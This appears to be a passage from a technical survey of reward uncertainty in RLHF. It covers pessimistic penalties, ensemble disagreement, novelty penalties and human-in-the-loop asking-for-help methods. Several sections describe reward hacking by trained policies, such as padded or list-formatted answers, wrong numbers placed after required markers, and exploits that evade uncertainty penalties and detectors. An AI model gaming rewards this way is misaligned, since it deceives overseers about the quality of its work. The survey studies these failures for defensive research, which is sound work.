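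The much simpler rule of choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. It removed 14.3 units, and the difference of 0.7 was far too small to distinguish from chance. Lail explains that the judge was about equally unfamiliar with all the items, so λ hardly varied and the method mostly followed the label counts. This limits the method's use for reinforcement learning, where every new response starts with no labels. Unless the regression finds real differences in how familiar the judge is with those responses, the method will rank them much as total uncertainty would.

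## Lowering uncertain rewards when nobody can be asked

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning score far more responses than people can review. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them all in about 700 GPU hours. At three minutes per response, reviewers would have needed 625,000 hours. If a detector had flagged only 1% of the responses, reviewing those would still have taken 6,250 hours.

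When there is no time to ask a person, the usual fallback is pessimism, which lowers each reward estimate according to how uncertain it is. A response that is almost certainly good then scores higher than one that might be excellent or terrible.

### How much to subtract

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the size of the reduction by treating a response's reward as a probability distribution p instead of a single number. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any distribution Q and wants the average reward to be as low as possible. Moving away from p has a price, β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

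r_eff = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) }

The opponent's best choice shifts probability toward low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / Z, where Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

To check this, solve the definition of Q* for p and substitute the result into the KL term. For any Q, the total becomes:

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p) = β · KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The minimum is therefore at Q = Q*, which gives:

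r_eff = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If the reward follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expectation equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula simplifies to:

r_eff = μ − σ²/(2β)

For example, when β = 1, a response with a mean reward of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an effective reward of 5 − 0.125 = 4.875. Another response to the same prompt, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, has an effective reward of 6 − 2 = 4. An ordinary reward model would rank the second response higher, but a pessimistic one ranks the first higher. Above β = 1.875, the pessimistic model also ranks the second response higher.

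The mathematics does not require lowering uncertain rewards, since the same paper shows that a Bayesian treatment without an opponent raises them. That treatment gives +β log E_p[e^(r/β)], so the second response would get 8 and the first 5.125. The case for pessimism is that optimization behaves like the opponent, because it selects the responses whose rewards are too high.

For an ensemble, p gives equal weight to each member's score. Suppose five reward models score a response 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1. Their average is 5 and their sample variance is 5.

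| β | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.78 | 4.75 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.16 | −20.00 |

The exact value approaches the average score as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. The normal approximation can fall far below the lowest score, even though no weighted average of the five scores can be lower than that score.

Small ensembles also estimate the variance badly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. If the five scores for each response in the first example were independent draws from that response's distribution, the estimated rewards would still favor the uncertain response about a third of the time.

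β is also hard to choose. The paper uses the same β for the penalty on the opponent and the usual KL penalty on the policy, which leaves engineers one fewer setting to tune. But Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs. At that value the formula multiplies the variance by 50, whereas the multiplier that worked best in their best-of-N tests was 0.5. The paper allows separate values, and engineers will probably need them. It reports no experiments, and notes that the reduction is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty. If the variance mostly reflects disagreement between people, the formula lowers the reward of any answer that readers disagree about.

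### Early penalties on ensemble disagreement

The first tests of pessimism on language models came before this formula but used versions of it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, labeling all the training comparisons and later measuring the true quality of the responses. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

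In best-of-N selection, ensembles improved the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. With noisy labels, the true reward eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not under either pessimistic rule. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing it took a penalty 20 times as large, which limited how much the policy improved.

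Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons labeled by people and were less optimistic. Averaging the scores of five reward models worked about as well as subtracting the standard deviation from that average, and taking the lowest score worked worse. On a summarization task, they used best-of-N to select summaries and compared these with the starting policy's summaries using a larger reward model. The selected summary scored higher in 90% of cases when the ensemble's members came from different pretraining runs, 87.3% when they shared a pretrained network, and 85.3% when a single reward model was used instead of an ensemble.

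Reinforcement learning still produced responses that every member overrated. When the researchers trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. Summarizers trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to make errors. These ensembles averaged their members' scores, but a penalty on disagreement would have changed little. If all five models add 2 points for a list, the average rises by 2 and the variance stays the same.

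The two experiments probably had different results because their labels contained different kinds of error. Random label errors affect each reward model slightly differently, so averaging and penalties can reduce their effect. Human annotators' habits, such as favoring longer summaries, affect every model in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same direction.

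The amount of reward hacking detected also depended on the judge. A large language model that had not been trained on the preference data detected more of it than a reward model that had. An engineer who evaluates a pessimistic policy with a reward model related to the original may therefore miss errors that both models make.

### Penalizing unfamiliar features

An uncertainty estimate that measures unfamiliarity directly doesn't depend on models disagreeing. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, built one for best-of-N selection with a single reward model. They adapted a technique from reinforcement learning that encourages agents to explore. A small network learns to predict another network's output, and the agent earns extra reward for reaching situations where the prediction is poor. Yu and colleagues reversed the sign, so that poor predictions lower the reward:

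1. They sampled responses from the policy to the training questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. These served as examples of typical responses and needed no labels.
2. They recorded the reward model's internal state after its tenth layer, T(x, y), for each response y to a question x.
3. They trained a separate predictor, P(x, y), to output the same numbers, minimizing the squared error.
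4. For each new response, they subtracted the prediction error from the reward:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

The predictor is accurate on responses like those it trained on and less accurate on others. Training the predictor required at most 5,000 examples, and calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as calculating the reward.

The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was an OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa. Besides new GSM8K questions, Yu and colleagues tested MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks from outside mathematics. They did not retrain the predictor for either. All the questions have known answers, so accuracy is a true measure of quality. This table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, then the accuracy at N = 512:

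| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

When the reward model alone selected the answer, generating more responses eventually made that answer worse on all three sets. The penalty removed most of this decline on GSM8K. Accuracy there still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although the paper describes it as rising steadily with the number of responses.

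On the two harder sets, the penalty did best without the reward model, and even on GSM8K the best setting gave the penalty 80% of the weight. The penalty alone picks the most typical response, so the results on the harder sets show how misleading the reward model had become. They do not show that the penalty can recognize a correct answer. A majority vote among the 512 answers would be a useful comparison, since it also favors typical responses.

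Part of the gain came from formatting. The prompts asked for the final number after a special marker, and the penalty favored responses that followed this instruction. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. For another question, a short, correct answer with the marker rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easier problems many responses give the right number in the wrong format. A format check would have produced some of the improvement.

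It mattered that the predictor learned the reward model's internal features. When it learned the output of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A predictor that copied the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of a simpler one, but its final accuracy was lower, at 80.2% against 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a very good predictor can also reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses, so those responses receive little penalty.

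They also proved that the method beats ordinary best-of-N in a simplified setting. Responses are points drawn from a normal distribution, and both the true reward and the learned reward are linear functions. The learned reward is exactly right in some directions, and the true reward doesn't depend on the others at all. Ordinary best-of-N then loses a fixed fraction of the best available reward:

fraction lost = 1 − 1/√(1 + ρ²)

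Here ρ is the standard deviation of the reward error divided by that of the true reward. If the two standard deviations are equal, best-of-N loses 29% of the best available reward, however large N becomes. With the penalty, the loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on N, while the best available reward grows slowly with N, so the fraction lost approaches zero.

The growth is so slow that the guarantee has little practical value. If ρ = 1 and the learned reward is unreliable in 100 directions of equal spread, N would have to exceed 10¹⁵⁰ before the bound guaranteed an improvement. The theorem also assumes that nothing valuable lies in the unfamiliar directions, which rules out the main drawback of pessimism, the loss of good but unusual responses. Yu and colleagues present the setting as an aid to intuition, not a realistic model of language.

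### Pessimism during reinforcement learning

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so these experiments don't show what happens when a policy trains against the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* proposes a method for that case. Its reward model predicts several quantiles of a response's rating, and conformal calibration turns them into an interval. A wide interval reduces the response's effect on training.

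The usual algorithm calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. In the paper's example, four responses answer a request for a brief tip. A good one scores 8, a padded one scores 20, and the average is 9, so their advantages are −0.15 and +1.66. Training would discourage the good answer and strongly encourage the padded one.

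The new formula treats part of the variation in rewards as noise. With n_i² as the noise variance calculated from the width of a response's interval, and s² as the variance that remains after subtracting the average noise variance:

advantage = s² / (s² + n_i²) · (r_i − average) / s

Suppose the padded response has a noise standard deviation of 10 and the others have 1. The padded response's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, but the good response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22, because the formula still compares the good response with an average that the padded response has inflated. Giving uncertain responses less weight in the average would help.

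The paper tested its uncertainty estimates but didn't train a policy with them, although its abstract reports less reward hacking. On the half of the test examples with the lowest uncertainty, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings on HelpSteer, 79% on UltraFeedback and 98.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 53%, 77% and 95.5% for the best of the other methods. The calibration assumes exchangeability, which a changing policy breaks, and the paper lists severe distribution shift as a limitation.

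Miao and colleagues derive a penalty from the Mahalanobis distance they use to detect reward hacking. Suppose the reward is a linear function of a response's internal representation h, and the learned weights are off by an unknown amount Δ. With C as the covariance of the starting policy's representations, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the resulting error:

|Δᵀh| ≤ √(ΔᵀCΔ) · √(hᵀC⁻¹h)

The first factor is the typical size of the error on the starting policy's responses, and the second is the new response's distance from them. A response three times as far away could be over-scored by three times as much, so the penalty grows with distance. The final version uses the distance from a reference point typical of the starting policy's responses, not from zero.

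Two other methods have worked in reinforcement learning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers rewards according to the model's uncertainty and disagreement among annotators. This cut reward hacking by 93.6% in GridWorld, a family of small simulated environments much simpler than language. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF* fine-tunes the reward model to be pessimistic. It reports that this prevents reward hacking without any KL penalty, so the policy can move far from its starting point.

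### Optimization against the penalty

A penalized reward is still a learned score, so optimization can still exploit its errors. The penalty counts against wrong responses that have high scores and high estimated uncertainty, but optimization will tend to find wrong responses that have high scores and low estimated uncertainty.

In best-of-N selection, the penalty only delays the problem as N grows. Suppose that 1% of a policy's responses exploit the reward model, and that the penalty eliminates 95% of these. One response in 2,000 is still an exploit with a high penalized reward. At N = 256, the penalty lowers the chance of selecting an exploit from 92% to 12%. At N = 5,120, the chance is 92% again, even with the penalty. A penalty that eliminates 95% of exploits therefore allows 20 times as many samples at the same risk.

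Reinforcement learning can quickly use up that margin. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose ordinary responses have a penalized reward of 5 and the remaining exploits have 8.

| β | Exploits among the trained policy's responses |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
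| 0.25 | 99% |

Training also changes which exploits are common. If two exploits start equally rare and both have a reward of 8, but one has a penalty of 4, then training at β = 1 makes the unpenalized exploit 55 times as common as the other. A detector's miss rate on the starting policy's exploits therefore understates its miss rate after training.

A policy can also lower its penalty without improving its answers. Yu and colleagues' penalty is lower for answers with familiar formatting, so a policy trained against it might learn to put a wrong number after the required marker.

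Engineers can search for these failures before the main training run. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* trains a policy to find responses that one reward model scores highly and another scores very low. The second score must be very low because a search for disagreement alone may return good responses that both models score well, but to different degrees. To test a pessimistic system, an engineer could instead train a policy on the reward after the uncertainty penalty, using a weak KL penalty, then ask people to judge its highest-scoring responses. Any bad responses among them are exploits that the uncertainty penalty failed to prevent.

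### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that conservative training can make later reward hacking worse. By "pessimism" they mean keeping the policy close to a reference model, not subtracting uncertainty from a reward. They first trained Qwen3-14B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference data without a separate reward model, and varied how strongly the policy was kept close to the reference at three levels. They then trained each policy by reinforcement learning on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three small reward models with no penalty for disagreement among them.

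The measure of reward hacking was the gap between the learned reward and the true accuracy, each divided by its starting value. The area under the positive part of this gap was 31.1 with the weakest restriction, 43.0 with the middle one and 145.8 with the strongest. If this pattern were reliable, engineers could not assume that a cautious first stage makes the second one safer.

The evidence is weak. Three results would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the reported significance below 0.05 is wrong. The weakest setting's gap also reached about −3 million, most likely because the measured accuracy started at zero and the formula divided later accuracies by a tiny constant. That would make the gap very negative whenever the policy answered anything correctly, leaving little positive area to count. The setting that seemed to have the least reward hacking may have gotten that result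 because of this division.

The measurements also conflict with Sahoo and colleagues' explanation that a strong restriction makes the policy's responses less varied and moves them away from the reward models' training data. The responses were about equally varied in all three cases, and the most restricted policy's responses were the closest to the training data. The paper's proof also contradicts the explanation, because it shows variety increasing with the restriction. The second stage used a different KL penalty for each policy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

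Disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09 as the responses moved closer to the training data. Distance from the training data and disagreement can therefore give opposite impressions of the same policy, and a penalty based on one may miss problems the other would catch. The experiment did not test lowering uncertain rewards, so it is not evidence against the results of Coste and colleagues or Yu and colleagues. Their experiments are better evidence that such penalties help, at least in best-of-N selection.

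### What pessimism loses compared with asking

Pessimism rejects good responses along with bad ones when both are unfamiliar. In the first example, the effective rewards were 4.875 for the safe response and 4 for the uncertain one. If the two distributions are accurate, the uncertain response is better 69% of the time. Choosing the safe one gives an average reward of 5, while choosing the one with the higher mean gives 6. Asking a reviewer who could always identify the better response would raise the average to 6.4, which is 1.4 points more than pessimism gives, before accounting for the reviewer's time.

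In practice, the response with the higher mean compares less favorably, because optimization selects responses whose means are overestimated. This is a reason to distrust the estimate of 6, but it doesn't show that this particular response is bad. Finding that out requires new information, such as a reviewer's judgment or a check of the response's claims.

Pessimism also produces no new labels, so the reward model stays as uncertain about an unfamiliar kind of response as it was before. New comparisons would reduce that uncertainty, but the penalty trains the policy away from such responses, so they become rarer in later data. The next policy will face the same penalty for them, even if people would have liked them.

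An engineer can recover part of this loss by applying the penalty during training and saving some of the penalized responses for reviewers to judge later. Responses with a high mean reward and a large penalty are good candidates because a label could reverse the system's choice, but the sample should also include penalized responses chosen at random. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that choosing comparisons to label by ensemble disagreement did not improve language reward models more than choosing them at random.

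## What has been proved and tested about asking for help

Asking a person takes longer than lowering an uncertain reward, but it adds information. People can't answer everything, so a useful system has to ask less often as it learns while still avoiding irreparable mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that this is impossible in general but possible under certain conditions.

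### A model of irreparable mistakes

In their model, an agent receives an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. Every action has a payoff between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of the payoffs, so tiny risks add up. An agent with a payoff of 0.99999 at every step has only a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million steps. To raise that chance to 99%, it needs a payoff of about 0.99999999 at every step.

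Regret is the difference between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent's. With μ as the payoff and x as the input at each step:

regret = Π μ(x, mentor's action) − Π μ(x, agent's action)

If the mentor is perfectly safe, regret is the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe. The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. This is stricter than the usual goal in online learning, where only the average loss per step has to approach zero. A car that kept crashing forever could meet the usual goal if its crash rate fell toward zero. The agent also never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

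The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that the mentor's action for a similar input is almost as safe as the mentor's action for the current one. With m(x) as the mentor's action for input x:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If L is 1 and two inputs are 0.01 apart, using the mentor's action for one input on the other lowers the payoff by at most 0.01. Whether this bound holds depends on how the inputs are represented. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would violate the bound.

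### Why occasional questions are not enough

Local generalization alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an algorithm asks for help on a share of inputs that approaches zero, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1. The mentor can be perfectly safe while the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

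The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action is harmless at the section's edges and becomes more dangerous toward the middle, where its payoff falls to 1 − L/(2f), the lowest that local generalization allows. Since both actions are harmless at every edge, the safe action in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that has never asked in a section has to guess and is wrong half the time.

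The number of sections has to suit the number of questions. Suppose L is 1 and the agent can ask 1,000 questions in a million steps:

| Sections | Average risk of a wrong action | Expected wrong actions | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0 | 100% |
| 31,623 | 0.0000079 | 484,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 499,500 | 88% |

With 1,000 sections, the agent can ask once in each and never has to guess. With a million, each wrong guess does so little harm that the agent will probably survive them all. The proof sets the number of sections to the geometric mean of the number of questions and the number of steps, which is 31,623 here. That is too many sections for the agent to ask about them all, but few enough that each mistake still matters. As T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls toward zero.

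A guarantee has to exclude tasks in which the safe action changes at random thousands of times over a short interval, even though real tasks are unlikely to be like this. Plaut and colleagues exclude them by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

One version of this assumption requires the class of policies to have a finite VC dimension and the inputs to be smooth, meaning that no region of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution. The other allows an adversary to choose the inputs but requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

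Under either version, the following algorithm works:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy. At each step, draw a candidate according to the weights and take its choice as the proposed action.
2. On a random share of steps, ask the mentor and lower the weight of every candidate that disagrees with the answer.
3. Among the stored answers in which the mentor took the proposed action, find the one whose input is nearest to the current input. If it is farther away than a threshold, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

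Learning from the random questions limits the number of wrong proposals, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. If the mentor took the proposed action for a nearby input, local generalization ensures that this action is nearly as safe as what the mentor would choose now. The check ignores answers with a different action, because braking in a similar situation is no evidence that accelerating is safe. The algorithm needs only the distances between inputs, not L or the representation of the inputs, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that an out-of-distribution detector could supply these distances.

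If the inputs have n dimensions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps with a question | Regret after a million steps | Steps needed before the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 | 10⁶ |
| 2 | 25% | 0.06 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 | 10⁴² |
| 100 | 97% | 0.93 | 10⁴⁰² |

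In ten dimensions, the agent could ask on 72% of steps and still have about an even chance of causing a catastrophe. The number of stored answers needed to put one near every possible input grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, the algorithm's distance threshold is about 0.0001 in one dimension and 0.27 in ten. Even with the larger threshold, covering the ten-dimensional space takes about half a million answers.

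These bounds guarantee almost nothing for text, because a language model's internal state contains thousands of numbers. Real inputs may behave as if they had fewer dimensions, and the algorithm may do better than its worst-case bound. But the omitted factors weaken the bounds, and the logarithm alone would raise the regret in one dimension from 0.01 to about 0.14.

A reward model's task partly fits this framework, with a pair of responses as the input, the two possible preferences as the actions, and the reviewer as the mentor. However, optimization conflicts with the smoothness assumption. If half of a policy's responses fall in a region that makes up one millionth of the input space, 1/σ is at least 500,000, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/σ. The version for adversarial inputs avoids this problem, but it excludes even some simple policy classes, such as those that choose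 one action below a cutoff on a line and the other above it.

### Irreversible environments

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the results to agents whose actions affect what happens later and which also have to earn reward. In the paper's example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent can't learn which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice, but a mentor can show it the right one.

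Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. Many earlier guarantees instead compared the agent with the best policy from whatever state the agent had reached, so an agent that wrecked its car could count as successful if it then did as well as possible with the wrecked car.

The algorithm is similar to the one for avoiding catastrophe and also earns reward without any changes. If the agent's actions are almost as safe as the mentor's in every possible sense of safety, the agent will mostly reach the same kinds of states as the mentor. The reward it loses is then at most T + 1 times the bound on the total harm from its less safe actions. Both the number of questions and the lost reward grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, that means asking on 3%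 of steps and losing 3% of the maximum reward in one dimension, or 53% of each in ten dimensions.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues acknowledge that these bounds are "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions. They also compare the algorithm's need for exact distances to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They suggest starting with existing data, so that the agent doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. A reward model already has such data in its training comparisons, but these may not cover the responses that optimization produces.

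### Preparing for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier approach that doesn't need a measure of distance. Its agent starts with a set of possible world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

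For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and β is 0.85. The agent considers the first two. If policy A would earn 0.9 in the first model and 0.2 in the second, and policy B would earn 0.6 and 0.5, the agent chooses B, because its worst case is 0.5 and A's is 0.2. Raising β to 0.95 would make the agent consider the third model too.

To decide whether to ask for help, the agent randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's behavior, weighted by probability. It asks when the mentor's expected reward under these models exceeds the agent's own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking approaches zero.

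They also proved a safety result about events that have never happened. It applies to any event that is simple enough to compute. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time by its own action is at least:

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world model. The constant c compares w with the probability of an altered model that gives zero reward forever after the event. The two models make identical predictions until the event happens, so no evidence before then can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the altered model, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent then chooses a different action or asks the mentor.

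The designers don't have to define which events are bad. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, setting β to 0.9999 gives a guarantee of at least 90%, but 0.99 gives no guarantee. With a realistic number of possible worlds, w would be far smaller and β would have to be even closer to 1. The result also applies to good events, so the agent avoids both unprecedented successes and disasters unless the mentor causes them first.

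Cohen and Hutter say that their agent is practical only for very simple collections of models. Their performance results also hold only in the limit, with no bound on how many questions the agent asks. Later work by Plaut and colleagues provides such bounds and avoids Bayesian inference, but it requires reliable distances.

### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested asking for help in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels. An agent trained on the training levels often jumps over the coin and keeps running to the right. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

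They trained this weak agent on the original levels and an expert agent on the test levels. Whenever the weak agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and any other outcome earned none. Each experiment used 1,000 test levels.

Five scores for deciding when to ask for help came from the weak agent's output: the probability of its likeliest action, the probability of the action it sampled, the raw network output for each of those two actions, and the entropy of all its action probabilities. The thresholds were percentiles of each score on the original levels. A threshold set to trigger a request on 20% of steps in the original levels also triggered one on about 20% of steps in the test levels. The scores therefore had nearly the same distribution in both, and moving the coin did not make the agent noticeably less certain overall.

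Asking for help still improved results at every ask rate, and the five scores did about equally well. But the agent asked most often at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the coin itself.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point and flags inputs that land far from it. It did clearly better than the five scores when it used the weak agent's internal state, but barely better when it used the game image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels.

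None of these methods beat asking at random with a fixed probability at every step, which did significantly better than the five scores and about as well as the anomaly detector on the internal state. Random asking probably did well because it often got the agent advice before it passed the coin. If the agent needs advice during the ten steps before the coin, asking with a 20% probability at each step gives it an 89% chance of getting advice in time, while asking only at the wall gives it no chance.

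Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to find out how much methods of asking for help could improve. At every step, each helper chose between the weak agent's action and the expert's. Engineers couldn't train such a helper for an unknown shift, but its performance gives a rough upper limit for other methods. Both helpers did far better than asking at random and also beat the expert playing alone, which suggests that the weak agent was sometimes better than the expert.

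The helpers asked at very different moments:

| Input to the helper | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Game image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Weak agent's internal state | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

The helper that used the internal state asked for help near ledges, where many of the coins were. It appears to have had no information about the coin itself. A detector can't use a feature that the network doesn't represent, as with the image classifiers that never learned to separate dogs from cats. Varying the coin's position during training would address the cause, but only if the developers had foreseen the shift.

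### Nineteen environments

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the test from CoinRun, a single game with one kind of shift, to 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five robot-arm tasks. They compared 23 methods and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding when to hand control to an expert.

They scored each method at several penalties for help. Each step of help reduces the agent's reward by α times the expert's average reward per step. Suppose an agent earns 8 points alone and 9 if the expert controls 30% of its steps, and the expert would earn 10 in the same number of steps. After the penalty, the agent's reward with help is 9 − 3α, so asking is worthwhile only if α is below one-third. The final score is the area under the curve of reward against α, so a method can't get the best score by doing well at only one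 penalty level.

No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple scores based on the agent's outputs significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in ten environments, although in CoinRun Deep SVDD had done better when it used the agent's internal state. Engineers therefore can't choose a method by its results on a different task.

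Danesh and colleagues also tested a way to set the threshold without access to the expert or the test environment. They trained a weaker agent on only a few of the training levels, used the ordinary agent as its expert, and chose the threshold that worked best for this pair. In most environments, choosing the threshold on the real test levels would have made little difference. But they left out environments where they couldn't create a suitably weak agent, and the method did badly in many of those. An engineer could try the same approach with a reward model by training a weaker copy on a small part of the data and treating the full model as the reviewer.

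The larger limitation was the set of rules from which the threshold was chosen. In ten environments, performance rose substantially when the researchers replaced these rules with networks trained by reinforcement learning on the test levels. In 15 of the 19 environments, such networks did better with the raw observations than with only the agent's internal state or action probabilities. This supports the finding from CoinRun that an agent trained only to act may not represent the information it needs to decide when to ask for help.

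### Language-model agents

Language models can ask for help in words and know much more about the world than a game-playing agent, but they still often fail to ask at the right time. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could get each missing piece by asking a specific question, which another language model answered in place of a person. Most of the gaps became apparent only after the agent had started working.

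The table gives the share of tasks solved within three attempts, the share of gaps that the agent asked about, and the share of its questions that concerned a real gap:

| Task and model | Solved with all information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
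| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

An agent must find all four gaps to solve a task that has four, so an agent that finds each gap 61% of the time will find all four only about 14% of the time in one attempt. The drop in solved tasks therefore makes it look as if the agents asked less often than they did, but most of them did miss more than half of the gaps.

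The benchmark combines the last two columns in a score called Ask-F1, equal to 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of relevant questions and R is the share of gaps found. With this score, an agent can't score well by asking about everything. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps by asking 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

Training can improve these scores. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a small reward for each relevant question, a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with programming, and vice versa. Each test used only 30 tasks, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

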